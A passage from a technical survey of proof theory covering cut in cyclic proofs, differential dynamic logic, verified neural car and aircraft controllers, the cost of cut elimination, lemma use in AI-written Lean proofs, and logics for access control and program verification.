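3. x ↦ z ∗ ls(z, y) ⇒ x ↦ z ∗ sl(z, y): remove the cell on both sides. What remains is line 1 with z in place of x.
4. x ↦ z ∗ sl(z, y) ⇒ sl(x, y): unfold sl(z, y). The case with two cells is easy, which leaves x ↦ z ∗ sl(z, w) ∗ w ↦ y ⇒ sl(x, y).
5. x ↦ z ∗ sl(z, w) ∗ w ↦ y ⇒ sl(x, y): unfold the right side into sl(x, w) ∗ w ↦ y and remove the last cell. What remains is line 4 with w in place of y.

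The lemma in line 4 says that adding a cell to the front of a backward list gives another backward list. Without it, the search can only keep unfolding ls, which produces sequents such as

x ↦ z₁ ∗ z₁ ↦ z₂ ∗ ls(z₂, y) ⇒ sl(x, y).

Removing a cell from the left would leave an invalid sequent, so the number of cells never falls, and each unfolding of ls increases it. A loop would have to unfold ls to satisfy the trace condition and also return to a sequent with the same number of cells. It cannot do both, so no cut-free cyclic proof exists.

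Kimura and colleagues also give an example for calculi with only one formula on the right. Let lsX(x, y) mean that the list has odd length or even length. To prove ls(x, y) ⇒ lsX(x, y) without cut, the search must at some point choose odd or even, but the length of the remaining list is never known. Without cut, a calculus with several formulas on the right can keep both possibilities and prove this sequent, but it still cannot prove ls(x, y) ⇒ sl(x, y).

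A cut-free prover's failure on such a sequent does not show that the program is wrong. The prover that James Brotherston and colleagues presented in 2011 has a cut rule, but uses it only to rearrange formulas, so it cannot find the lemma above. SLEEK, another prover, accepts lemmas from its users, and some later tools construct induction hypotheses during proof search.

Proof search would be easier if the necessary cut formulas came from a small, predictable set. In *Restriction on cut in cyclic proof system for symbolic heaps*, Saotome, Nakazawa and Kimura call a cut formula presumable if it could occur in a cut-free attempt to prove the goal, and they show that presumable cuts are not enough. *Cyclic-proof Systems for Symbolic Heaps Require Cut Formulas Outside Initial Signatures* (Saotome and Nakazawa, 2025) goes further and shows that the necessary cut formulas can fall outside the problem's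 signature, or vocabulary, so a prover may have to invent predicates that the user never defined.

Cut elimination also fails in cyclic proof systems for logics other than separation logic. *The failure of cut-elimination in cyclic proof for first-order logic* gives a counterexample with two definitions of addition, where one implies the other but the cyclic proof needs cut. In the paper that accompanies the 2021 slides, Saotome, Nakazawa and Kimura (2021) prove that cut elimination fails for bunched logic even if inductive predicates take no arguments, so limiting the number of arguments does not restore it in that logic. *A study for recovering the cut-elimination property in cyclic proof systems* (2022) also considers limiting the number of arguments, and its main theorem is another counterexample to cut elimination.

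A failure of cut elimination in one calculus does not rule out a decision procedure based on another. For example, *Completeness of Cyclic Proofs for Symbolic Heaps* (Tatsuta and colleagues, 2018) gives a complete cyclic proof system and a decision procedure for symbolic heaps with a broad class of inductive definitions.

### Proving facts about motion

A car's software acts at separate moments, but the car moves continuously between them. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, describes such hybrid systems. It extends dynamic logic with programs of the form x′ = θ & H, where x changes at rate θ for any length of time, as long as H stays true. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports its use for highway traffic, aircraft collision avoidance, the European Train Control System and surgical robots.

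We can prove that a property F always holds by solving the differential equation, but most equations have no convenient solution. Even x′ = y, y′ = −x, which describes rotation, leads to sines and cosines, whose arithmetic is undecidable. Differential invariants avoid the need for a solution. In the rule given by Platzer (2011) in *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination*, we differentiate both sides of each inequality in F, replace x′ by θ, and check that the resulting inequalities hold everywhere in H. If they do and F is true at the start, F stays true.

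For the rotation, suppose we want to prove that the point (x, y) always stays at least a distance r from the centre, that is, x² + y² ≥ r². The derivative of the left side is 2xx′ + 2yy′, and substituting the equations gives 2xy − 2yx = 0. The right side is constant, so its derivative is also 0, and the condition 0 ≥ 0 holds.

Checking a proposed differential invariant is decidable, because it only involves polynomials over the real numbers. Finding one is harder, and whether a formula is a differential invariant can depend on how it is written. If x′ = −x, then x² ≤ 25 is a differential invariant, since its derivative condition is −2x² ≤ 0. The equivalent formula −5 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 5 is not, because its condition includes 0 ≤ −x, which is false for positive x.

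### Differential cuts

Consider a car with position x, velocity y and constant acceleration 1. If x and y both start at 0 or above, they should stay there:

x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 → [x′ = y, y′ = 1](x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0).

To use the goal itself as a differential invariant, we must show that y ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 0 hold everywhere, but the first is false for negative y. Platzer shows that it is unsound to assume the invariant while checking its derivative, even though the induction rule for loops allows a similar assumption. For example, let x′ = 1 and y′ = y, and take the invariant −(x − y)² ≥ 0, which is equivalent to x = y. The derivative condition is −2(x − y)(1 − y) ≥ 0, which is true if x = y. The faulty rule would therefore prove that x and y stay equal, although they diverge from x = y = 2, where x′ = 1 and y′ = 2.

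A differential cut adds an assumption safely by proving it first. To prove that F stays true, it first proves that another formula C stays true, then adds C to the domain H. For the accelerating car, the steps are:

1. Prove that y ≥ 0 stays true. Its derivative condition is 1 ≥ 0.
2. Add y ≥ 0 to the domain, so the motion becomes x′ = y, y′ = 1 & y ≥ 0.
3. Prove that x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 stays true. The conditions are y ≥ 0, which the domain now supplies, and 1 ≥ 0.

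Platzer's main theorem is that differential cuts add deductive power. The formula above cannot be proved without one, however many differential invariants the proof combines. The published argument compares the highest powers of x and y in the polynomials of a supposed invariant. One step does not account for terms that cancel, as they do in the derivative of x − y²/2, which is y − y = 0. However, a different argument shows that the theorem is still true.

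Suppose a proof uses no differential cut. The derivative of each polynomial in its invariants must then have a fixed sign everywhere, so no such polynomial can both rise and fall as the car moves. When y is positive, the invariants must also distinguish x = 0 from negative x. The truth of a polynomial inequality can change only where the polynomial is 0. There are finitely many polynomials, so one must be 0 at infinitely many points of the line x = 0, and therefore along the whole line.

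A car at any point with x < 0 crossed x = 0 earlier while moving backwards and will cross it again later while moving forwards. The polynomial is 0 at both crossings. Since it cannot both rise and fall between them, it is also 0 at the car's current point. It is therefore 0 for every negative x and, being a polynomial, 0 everywhere. Such a polynomial cannot distinguish any two points, so the supposed proof does not exist.

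Gentzen showed that ordinary cuts can always be eliminated, but differential cuts cannot, although some are avoidable. Platzer had earlier conjectured that proofs of certain air traffic control properties needed differential cuts. A search through formulas with 252 unknown coefficients found no single invariant that could replace the cuts, but Platzer later constructed one.

Some proofs also need a variable that is not in the problem. If x′ = −x, then a positive x stays positive, but differential invariants and cuts alone cannot prove this. The proof adds a variable y with y′ = y/2 and shows that xy² = 1 stays true, since the derivative of xy² is −xy² + xy² = 0. As y² is never negative, x must be positive.

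Verification of hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no set of rules can turn dL into a decision procedure. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026), Abou El Wafa and Platzer identify a fragment whose specifications stay true under very small disturbances, and prove that every true reachability property in this fragment has a proof. If the property is false, a proof search may run forever, as in first-order logic. Other researchers are trying to find proofs faster, including with language models, as in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026).

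### Controllers that are neural networks

A neural network has too many numerical operations to reason about directly in dL. Its designers can instead prove a general control rule safe and then check that the network satisfies it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the method with a car whose position p must stay above 0. A controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds, and the control rule allows any v with p + Tv > 0. If T is 1 and p is 3, for example, the controller may set any velocity above −3.

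KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, can prove that this rule keeps the car safe forever, using p > 0 (with T > 0) as the loop invariant. It remains to show that the network's output v satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every p > 0. This condition contains no loop or differential equation, so software for analysing neural networks can check it. If the check succeeds, the safety guarantee carries over to the system with the network in control, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

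Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight. There is a separate network for each previous advisory. They analysed eight networks, ignoring "clear of conflict" advisories, and found two safe and six unsafe. Each unsafe network had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs that violated the condition. In one case, bad advice led to a near collision six seconds later. The two safe networks were not safe when the other aircraft was climbing or descending, as a partial analysis found counterexamples for both. The networks had 270 artificial neurons each and were the largest verified in the study.

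Prebet and colleagues studied a car following another on a highway. The goal is for the cars to stay at least one car length apart, but this condition is not a loop invariant, because the rear car may already be going too fast to stop in time. The invariant also requires that if both cars braked now, the rear one as weakly as the model permits and the front one as hard as possible, they would still stop a safe distance apart.

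They trained a network in a simulator and found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. When the front car braked hard, the network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated trips. They then used the proved control rule to check each action while the car drove. Replacing unsafe actions with a fallback reduced the crashes to zero, as did choosing the network's most likely safe action. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also combines a KeYmaera X model with checks during driving, for a controller in the self-driving software Autoware.

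A second network, trained with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 tests, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 8,713 when the front car braked hard.

The study also found differences between the model and the simulator. In the simulator's default settings, an action called "brake" could make the car accelerate. In 221 simulations, the car crashed although it braked as the proof required, because the simulator calculated its motion in steps that were too large. Smaller steps prevented these crashes. The proof applies only to a car that moves and brakes as the model describes.

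Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the earlier work joined the proof about the neural network to the proof about the physical system by hand. They extended the specification language Vehicle so that it can export the network's condition to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda or Imandra. In each prover, they showed that a simulated car with a neural controller never leaves the road, despite limited crosswinds and sensor errors. In Rocq, they also proved a medical device safe for unlimited time, modelling its physical behaviour continuously.

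The combined proof has the form of a cut on a condition ψ. One part shows that the network satisfies ψ, and the other shows that any controller satisfying ψ keeps the system safe. For the car in the crosswind, ψ only requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of a value calculated from the last two position readings when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. An engineer can therefore retrain the network and check ψ again without repeating the proof about the road and the wind.

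## What cut-free proofs cost, and when to keep the cut rule

The safety proofs for neural controllers in the previous section have the form of a cut on a condition ψ. Removing the cut puts a copy of the proof of ψ at each place where the part about the road uses ψ, so one use needs one copy and ten uses need ten. The copying happens at contractions, where the reduction procedure has to supply a separate proof for each merged copy of the cut formula. Carbone (1999) describes the resulting cut-free proof as many copies of the same subproof, which may themselves contain copies of smaller ones.

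### Ten lemmas and 1,024 copies

Suppose a server numbers its requests, and let P(x) mean that it answers request x. We assume P(0) and the rule "for every x, P(x) → P(x + 1)", and want to prove P(1,024). To keep the example simple, there is no induction rule, and addition is a calculation that needs no proof. Ten lemmas are enough:

- Lemma 1: for every x, P(x) → P(x + 2). The proof uses the rule twice, at x and at x + 1.
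- Lemma 2: for every x, P(x) → P(x + 4). The proof uses lemma 1 twice.
- Lemmas 3 to 10 continue in the same way, up to P(x) → P(x + 1,024).

Applying lemma 10 to 0 finishes the proof. If we remove the lemmas, the proof of lemma 10 contains two copies of the proof of lemma 9, four of lemma 8, and so on, down to 512 of lemma 1. Each copy of lemma 1's proof uses the original rule twice. With n lemmas, the cut-free proof uses the rule 2ⁿ times.

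Every cut-free proof of P(1,024) must use all 1,024 instances of the rule. Without cut, a proof can use the rule only by substituting particular numbers for x. Suppose a proof never used P(600) → P(601). We could then make P true up to 600 and false from 601 on. Every assumption the proof used would be true but P(1,024) would be false, which is impossible if the proof is sound. The same argument applies to every other instance.

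### Lemmas about lemmas

The growth is far worse when lemmas are about other lemmas. The ten lemmas above differ only in the length of the jump, so one formula can replace them. Let J₁(x) be "for every y, P(y) → P(y + 2ˣ)". Then J₁(0) is the original rule, and J₁(x) implies J₁(x + 1), because two jumps of 2ˣ make one of 2ˣ⁺¹.

J₁ is therefore true of 0 and passes from each number to the next, which is all we assumed about P. We can repeat the construction with J₁ in place of P, defining J₂(x) as "for every y, J₁(y) → J₁(y + 2ˣ)", then define J₃ from J₂, and so on. Taking y = 0 in each definition shows that J₂(x) implies J₁(2ˣ), J₃(x) implies J₂(2ˣ), and so on. Five such formulas give the following chain, in which each statement implies the next:

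J₅(0), J₄(1), J₃(2), J₂(4), J₁(16), P(65,536).

A sixth formula would extend the chain to P(2^65,536), whose argument has 19,729 digits. The numbers form a tower of exponentials (2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and so on), each 2 to the power of the one before. A cut-free proof still needs a separate instance of the rule for every number below the target.

*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) gives this construction and traces the idea back to Gentzen. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved the first lower bounds of this kind in 1979. They found sequences of first-order sequents that have short proofs with cut, but whose shortest cut-free proofs grow like the tower, so no fixed number of exponentials can bound their growth. In Buss's version, the height of the proof with cut is proportional to the number of formulas J₁, J₂ and so on, and its size is polynomial in that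 number if these formulas are written compactly.

The known upper bound is close to this. Let d be the greatest depth of any cut formula, counting nested connectives and quantifiers, and let h be the height of the proof. Then there is a cut-free proof of size at most a tower of d + 1 twos with h at the top. Orevkov's examples needed a tower of height about d/4, and later examples needed about d/2. Buss raised the height to d minus a small constant, which refuted a published claim that d/2 is always enough. A few deeply nested lemmas can therefore shorten a proof far more than many simple ones.

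The length of cut-free proofs also depends on the other rules of the calculus. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) discusses calculi with quantifier rules that differ from those of LK. Cut-free proofs in these calculi can be shorter than cut-free LK proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Boolos's example

*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) argues against systems without lemmas, using the example of a valid first-order inference that has a short proof in natural deduction. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026), that proof fills a few pages and uses a handful of lemmas, while a cut-free proof would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

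Boolos criticized the method of trees, a cut-free system common in logic textbooks. In a passage quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required*, he argues that the advantage of natural deduction lies mainly in allowing lemmas, and less in resembling everyday reasoning. He holds that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible without appealing to earlier conclusions.

A single exponential is enough to make a proof this long. With 300 lemmas instead of ten, the server example needs 2³⁰⁰ instances of its rule, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

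### Propositional logic and cuts on subformulas

In classical propositional logic, eliminating cuts makes proofs at most exponentially larger. For a valid sequent with n connectives, the search with invertible rules described earlier finds a cut-free proof with fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ sequents. Some families of formulas have short proofs with cut but only exponentially long ones without it.

Cut-free search can even be slower than filling in a truth table. Consider four formulas that contradict one another:

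p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ ¬q.

A truth table for two letters, p and q, has four rows, one for each combination of truth values. A cut-free search might begin by splitting p ∨ q into a case where p is true and a case where q is true. These cases overlap, so the search may repeat work for the combination where both are true. The repetition is small with two letters but grows quickly with more. *Are tableaux an improvement on truth-tables?* shows that analytic tableaux, a standard cut-free method, give proofs of some formulas that are longer than their truth tables by more than any polynomial factor.

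Marco Mondadori's system KE avoids the overlap by making cut its only branching rule. Cut splits a proof into a case where some formula A is true and a case where A is false. The other rules include inferring B from A ∨ B and ¬A, and inferring ¬A from A → B and ¬B.

KE refutes the four formulas by splitting on p. The last two formulas give q and ¬q if p is true, and the first two give them if p is false. Alice's request to the library needs no split. If d is false, s → d gives ¬s and t → d gives ¬t, but s ∨ t and ¬s give t, which contradicts ¬t. The cut-free proof in the first section had to consider students and staff separately.

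An unrestricted cut rule would bring back the problem of guessing A. The monograph *Investigations into the Complexity* explains that cuts cannot be eliminated from KE but can be restricted to subformulas of the theorem. The search therefore considers only finitely many formulas, as a decision procedure requires. *Bivalent semantics, generalized compositionality and analytic classic-like tableaux for finite-valued logics* (2014) credits Marcello D'Agostino and Mondadori with proving that KE proofs are at most polynomially longer than truth tables, while truth tables can be much longer than KE proofs. It extends the first result to logics with any finite number of truth values. Programs that test whether propositional formulas can be true similarly choose a letter, try both truth values and draw the immediate consequences.

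These restricted cuts do not shorten the server proof. Its lemmas, such as "for every x, P(x) → P(x + 2)", are not subformulas of the sequent to be proved, even counting substitution instances. Buss proves the lower bound for all proofs whose cut formulas have no quantifiers, so cuts on statements about particular requests do not help. Only general lemmas, which a person or a program has to invent, make that proof short.

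### Why prove the theorem and then keep the rule

Cut elimination shows that the same sequents are provable with and without the cut rule. The consistency proof relies only on this fact. It does not require constructing the cut-free version of a real proof, so the length of that version does not matter. Users can therefore keep using cut to apply lemmas, and a proof checker can check the short proof as it stands.

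Some very weak theories of arithmetic cannot prove that 2ˣ exists for every x, so they cannot prove cut elimination either. In such a theory, "there is no proof of a contradiction" is a stronger statement than "there is no cut-free proof of a contradiction".

Length matters in automated proof search because a cut-free prover can run out of time on a formula that has a one-page proof with lemmas. It is reasonable to use cut-free search, or search with restricted cuts, on small problems where the tool must also be able to return "not provable". For longer arguments, people or programs can propose lemmas and the automatic search can try to prove each one.

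### Lemmas in AI-written proofs

Many AI theorem provers follow this arrangement. In Lean, the command *have* makes a cut by introducing an intermediate claim, with its proof, for use in the rest of the main proof. Varambally and colleagues reported in 2025 that their prover Hilbert, which splits difficult goals into lemmas and splits those again if necessary, solved 462 of the 660 university competition problems in PutnamBench. This result does not show how much the lemmas contributed, because Hilbert also differs from other provers in its language models and the computation it uses.

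Aryal measured the effect of lemmas in finished proofs, comparing mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, with two human research projects and several collections written by AI. The AI collections include 96 projects from OpenAI's library, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and a proof about sphere packing by Math Inc's system Gauss. For each proof of at least ten steps, a program calculated how large the proof would be with every internal lemma removed, without writing out the expanded proof.

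| Collection | Proofs with a lemma | Lemmas used more than once | Proofs that are longer with their lemmas | Share of possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 17% | 25% | 13% | 73% |
| Human research projects | 33% | 22% | 26% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 47% | 16% | 40% | 31% |
| AxiomProver (Putnam) | 73% | 10% | 67% | 30% |
| Gauss (sphere packing) | 54% | 9% | 50% | 14% |

The last column compares what the author's lemmas save with what a program could save by naming repeated subproofs. Part of the difference between mathlib and OpenAI comes from automated tactics, which write long, repetitive passages into a proof. Among proofs without these tactics, the figures are 86% for mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. The measure finds repeated subproofs only if the copies are identical, so it would miss a general lemma like those in the server example, which applies to a different x each time.

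A few mathlib proofs contain hundreds of nested lemmas, and removing the lemmas would make these proofs 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large. This growth is comparable to that of the server example with 300 lemmas, not to a tower of exponentials. Aryal concludes that none of the collections comes near Boolos's example. Even proofs that grow this much are rare. In every collection, the author's lemmas could halve the length of at most 2.3% of proofs.

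Most of the AI systems' lemmas therefore do not shorten the finished proof, since a lemma used once only adds the step of naming it. They may still have helped the systems find the proof, because a prover can work on each lemma separately, keep the ones it has proved and retry the others. The study examined only finished proofs, so it did not measure how much this helped.

### When learning from lemmas helps

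A trained prover can make a mistake at every step, so proof length also affects how reliably it succeeds. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) prove an upper bound on how much errors in judging the next step reduce a prover's success. For a given size of error, the bound is proportional to the average number of steps the prover takes.

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, ask when learning from proofs with lemmas helps. In their model, a state is a list of open goals, an action is a proof step, and a verifier determines the next state. Two students learn to imitate a teacher's successful proofs. The flat student learns from proofs with every lemma expanded. The hierarchical student learns to predict which parts the proof can reuse, and then proves each part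 once.

At each step, a student tries the k actions it considers most likely. The flat student's probability of failure is at most

L × (η + c·eᵖ).

Here L is the average number of decisions in the teacher's proof, and η is the probability that the teacher's next action is not among the k actions it chooses most often. The student's prediction error is e, and c and p are constants. The hierarchical student has a similar bound, with a smaller L and an added term for the probability of choosing an unsuitable plan.

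The example uses a chain of seven implications from A to B to prove the goal (B ∧ B) ∧ (B ∧ B). The flat student needs four copies of the chain and three steps to combine them, for a total of 31 decisions. The hierarchical student needs ten, seven for the chain and one for each of three reusable parts. Each further level joins two copies of the previous goal. With ten levels in total, the flat student needs 8,191 decisions and the hierarchical student needs 18.

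The main theorem converts these counts into numbers of training proofs. If the prediction error falls in proportion to N^(−γ) with N training proofs, the numbers that guarantee a given success rate differ by a factor of about (L_flat / L_hier)^(1/(pγ)). The exponent is more than 2 for the learning rates derived in the paper, so at ten levels the factor is more than 200,000, ignoring constants. The factor grows exponentially with the number of levels.

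The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both students' errors must fall at the same rate, with similar constants, however many levels there are.
- The teacher must be extremely predictable. For a failure rate of 10% at ten levels, the flat student's η can be at most about 1 in 160,000.
- The hierarchical student must be able to predict a suitable plan from the theorem alone.
- The flat student must treat every copy of a goal as a new problem. A student that recognises repeated goals may avoid the extra cost.

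The theorem also compares only numbers of training proofs that are *sufficient*, so the flat student might need far fewer than its bound suggests. Showing that it needs exponentially more would require proving that it cannot learn faster than assumed and that the search rarely recovers from a mistake by finding another proof.

The example overstates how much removing cuts from a sequent calculus lengthens a proof. A cut-free proof can first use →L to work along the chain, putting B on the left, and then split the goal. At ten levels, this takes 7 + 1,023 = 1,030 steps instead of 8,191. The remaining growth comes from the goal, which contains 1,024 copies of B. The server example does not have this weakness, since its goal is just P(1,024).

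The exponential advantage arises only in proofs that reuse the same lemmas at many levels. In Aryal's measurements, AI systems used 84% to 91% of their lemmas at most once, so this advantage probably explains little of their current success. It may matter more for systems that learn to build and reuse a library of general lemmas, as mathematicians do.

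## Choosing a logic for access policies, programs and agents

The choice of logic for a specification depends on four questions. It helps to answer them in this order, because each answer rules out candidates before the next question.

1. What do the formulas have to express? Writing out a few real requirements usually settles this. A requirement about who vouches for whom needs a "says" operator, and a requirement about a loop needs induction or time. If every requirement combines plain yes-or-no facts, propositional logic is enough, and anything richer costs speed for no benefit.
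2. Must a tool always answer? If so, the logic has to be decidable. If requesters bring their own proofs, it need not be.
3. How fast must the answer come? A check that runs whenever a programmer saves a file has perhaps a second, while an overnight audit has hours. Complexity classes describe the worst case, so a trial on the project's own formulas is a better guide than the class alone.
4. What does somebody have to prove about the logic itself? One model is enough for consistency. A claim about every possible proof, such as "no proof of this request can rely on that person's statements", usually calls for a cut-free calculus.

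### Other routes to the same guarantees

A decision procedure or a consistency proof is often easier to get without a cut-free calculus. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) proved that a logic of choices and duties over time is decidable. They used filtration, which merges worlds to limit the size of countermodels, as Fischer and Ladner did for PDL. Filtration suits a new logic that has clear models but no good calculus. However, there are usually far too many models to check in practice, and a positive answer comes without a proof that somebody else could check.

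Automata are the natural choice for temporal logics because mature tools exist and the same automata can be used for model checking. A cyclic proof is worth the effort mainly when a person needs to understand why a formula holds.

Many questions about programs concern numbers, arrays or strings of bits, whose meaning is fixed in advance, such as whether x ≤ y and y + 1 ≤ z imply x < z. An SMT solver can answer this by calculation because it combines a search over truth values with special procedures for such theories. A sequent calculus with axioms for addition would have to search through instances of the axioms. The solver is the better choice as long as the formulas belong to its theories, but it has no built-in support for an operator like "says".

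Proving a logic sound in a model is usually the easiest way to show that it is consistent, as with S5 and higher-order logic. A cut-free calculus is preferable when the tool should return a readable proof or a countermodel, when a new logic has no accepted models, or when the guarantee is about the proofs themselves, as in access control.

### Access control: who can influence a decision

The library's policy in the first section left out who asserts what. In 2006, Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, gave an intuitionistic sequent calculus for policies with the operator "says". A person, organisation or program that makes statements is a principal. Besides ordinary goals, the calculus has goals of the form "K affirms A", which means that A holds from the standpoint of the principal K. The rules for "says" are short:

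- To prove K says A, prove K affirms A.
- To prove K affirms A, it is enough to prove A.
- If K says A is among the assumptions and the goal is K affirms C, the proof may add A to the assumptions.

In the last rule, both occurrences of K must be the same principal, so a proof can use the content of K's statement only when deriving something K affirms. So A → (K says A) is provable, but neither (K says A) → A nor (K says A) → (L says A), for a different principal L, is provable.

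Garg and Pfenning chose an intuitionistic logic partly because, in the classical version, a single false certificate would commit its issuer to every statement in the language. Suppose the university wrongly certifies that Bob is a student. Classically, Bob either is a student or is not. If he is not, then the university also affirms that he is not, since every principal affirms all truths. The university therefore affirms a contradiction, from which every other statement follows.

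Now let L be the library, U the university, s "Alice is a student" and d "Alice may download". The policy and the certificate are:

- L says ((U says s) → d)
- U says s

The proof that L says d works backwards as follows.

1. To prove L says d, prove L affirms d.
2. The goal is about L, so add the content of L's statement, (U says s) → d, to the assumptions.
3. Use this implication. Its left side, U says s, is the certificate, which leaves d as a new assumption.
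4. To prove L affirms d, prove d, which is now an assumption.

Suppose a stranger, Mallory, adds the statement "Mallory says d". A proof can use its content only while proving a goal of the form "Mallory affirms C". By a refined version of the subformula property, every goal in a cut-free proof comes from a part of the sequent that occurs as something to be proved. Mallory's statement occurs only as an assumption, so no goal of the form "Mallory affirms C" arises, and the proof cannot use the statement's content. The same argument shows that adding "Mallory says ⊥" would do no harm.

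This is the simplest case of what Garg and Pfenning call non-interference. If a principal K occurs nowhere in the policy or the request, and the policy contains no usable rule about *all* principals, then adding a statement by K does not change whether the request is provable. The argument depends on cut elimination, because a proof with cut could introduce a lemma about K that appears in neither the policy nor the request. Garg and Pfenning checked most of the logic's basic properties in Twelf, a system for formalizing logics.

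The theorem doesn't apply to the university, because the policy names it. For such cases the paper defines a flow analysis, which keeps only the principals and predicates in each formula and records which principal-predicate pairs could lead to which others. Here the policy gives a single arrow, from "U says something about students" to "L says something about downloads". No arrow leads from the university's statements about *downloads* to the library's, so adding "U says d" cannot affect what the library says about downloads.

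The flow analysis always terminates, although the full logic is undecidable. It deliberately ignores which individual a statement concerns, so it reports that a certificate for Bob might affect a decision about Alice. A reported flow may therefore not exist and needs a closer look, but a report of no flow is guaranteed to be correct if policies do not create new principals. Garg and Pfenning regard this condition as a mild restriction in practice.

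The larger example has four hospitals. The first accepts other hospitals' statements about which doctor treats which patient, and recognises a new hospital if two known ones vouch for it. The analysis shows that another hospital's statements about who may read a patient's records cannot influence the first hospital's decision about who may read them, but its statements about who treats the patient can. The logic offers no protection if a trusted hospital lies about who treats a patient.

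Garg and Pfenning also advise against negation in policies. Proving that someone is not on a list of banned users may require every fact in a distributed system, and a search that misses one site could let a banned user in.

A simpler language is often enough. Binder, which Garg and Pfenning discuss, uses rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", taken from the database language Datalog, and answers queries in polynomial time. *SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) similarly treats an access request as a query against a set of logical clauses. A simpler language is usually the better choice if the guard has to find the answer itself. The richer logic is worth using when requesters can supply proofs and administrators need to know whose statements matter. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2020) later proved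 non-interference for a logic with all the first-order connectives, which also covers policies on how information may flow.

### Program verification: a quick answer from a weaker logic

A program verifier may face thousands of propositional questions, and some will be hard because classical provability is co-NP-complete. Orthologic is a weaker logic that a program can decide in quadratic time. It keeps most familiar laws, including excluded middle, double negation and De Morgan's laws, but not the distributive law

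p ∧ (q ∨ r) ⇒ (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r).

A geometric model shows how this law can fail. Let each formula stand for the origin of a plane, a line through the origin or the whole plane. Conjunction is intersection, A ∨ B is the smallest of these sets that contains both A and B, and ¬ turns a line through a right angle. Let q be the horizontal axis, r the vertical axis and p a diagonal. Then q ∨ r is the whole plane, so the left side is the diagonal p. But p meets each axis only at the origin, so the right side is the origin.

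The sequent calculus for orthologic is the classical one restricted to sequents with at most two formulas in total. A classical proof of distribution begins by splitting the assumption p ∧ (q ∨ r) into p and q ∨ r, but together with the conclusion that makes three formulas, so orthologic does not allow this step. The alternatives are to drop p or q ∨ r, or to choose one side of the disjunction on the right, and each leads to a sequent that is not even classically valid.

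This restriction excludes even Alice's original request, s → d, t → d, s ∨ t ⇒ d, which is not valid in orthologic if the three assumptions are joined by ∧ and → stands for "not … or". In the plane, let s be the horizontal axis, t the vertical axis and d a diagonal. All three assumptions then equal the whole plane, but d does not. Every law of orthologic is also a classical law, so any request that an orthologic prover accepts is classically valid, but a request it rejects may be classically valid too.

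The speed comes from the subformula property, which cut elimination guarantees. In a search that starts from a sequent with n subformulas, each of the two places in a sequent is either empty or holds one of those subformulas, marked as left or right, so the search can reach at most (2n + 1)² sequents. For n = 100 this bound is 40,401, while the corresponding bound for classical logic is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰.

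A plain recursive search can still take exponential time, since it may try to prove the same sequent over and over. The remedy is to store each answer in a table. Guilloud and Pit-Claudel implemented several versions of this in Coq. Looking up a sequent takes time too, because comparing two long formulas means reading both, so their fastest version numbers the subformulas in advance and compares only the numbers. They timed the programs on equations such as

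(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ … = (x₂ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₄ ∨ x₃) ∧ …

The table gives the results for 30 variables, ignoring logarithmic factors in the growth rates.

| Program | Growth of running time | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| btauto, Coq's own Boolean solver | Exponential at worst | 20.94 |
| Orthologic, answers stored in a list | n⁵ | 9.44 |
| Orthologic, answers stored in a search tree | n³ | 0.23 |
| The same, with numbered subformulas | n² | 0.17 |
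| Separate program that writes out a proof | n² | 0.05 |

These equations are easy for orthologic because proving them only requires swapping the sides of each disjunction. They confirm the growth rates but do not show how often real verification questions are this easy. For the versions that store answers, Guilloud and Pit-Claudel proved in Coq only that a "yes" is correct, which is all a tool for building proofs needs. The separate program in the last row has no correctness proof, but Coq checks each proof it produces, so a bug could make the program fail but could not make Coq accept a false theorem.

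Orthologic can also be part of a complete classical solver. Guilloud and Pit-Claudel's solver picks a letter, tries both truth values as KE does, and simplifies the formula with orthologic after each choice. It consistently beat btauto on 80 random formulas of a kind believed to be hard, with up to 20 variables. The program verifier Stainless and the proof assistant Lisa also use orthologic to simplify formulas before applying slower methods.

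### The duties of an artificial agent

Logics of agency describe what agents can and ought to bring about. The best-known family is STIT, short for "sees to it that". *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives cut-free calculi for deontic versions, which include duties.

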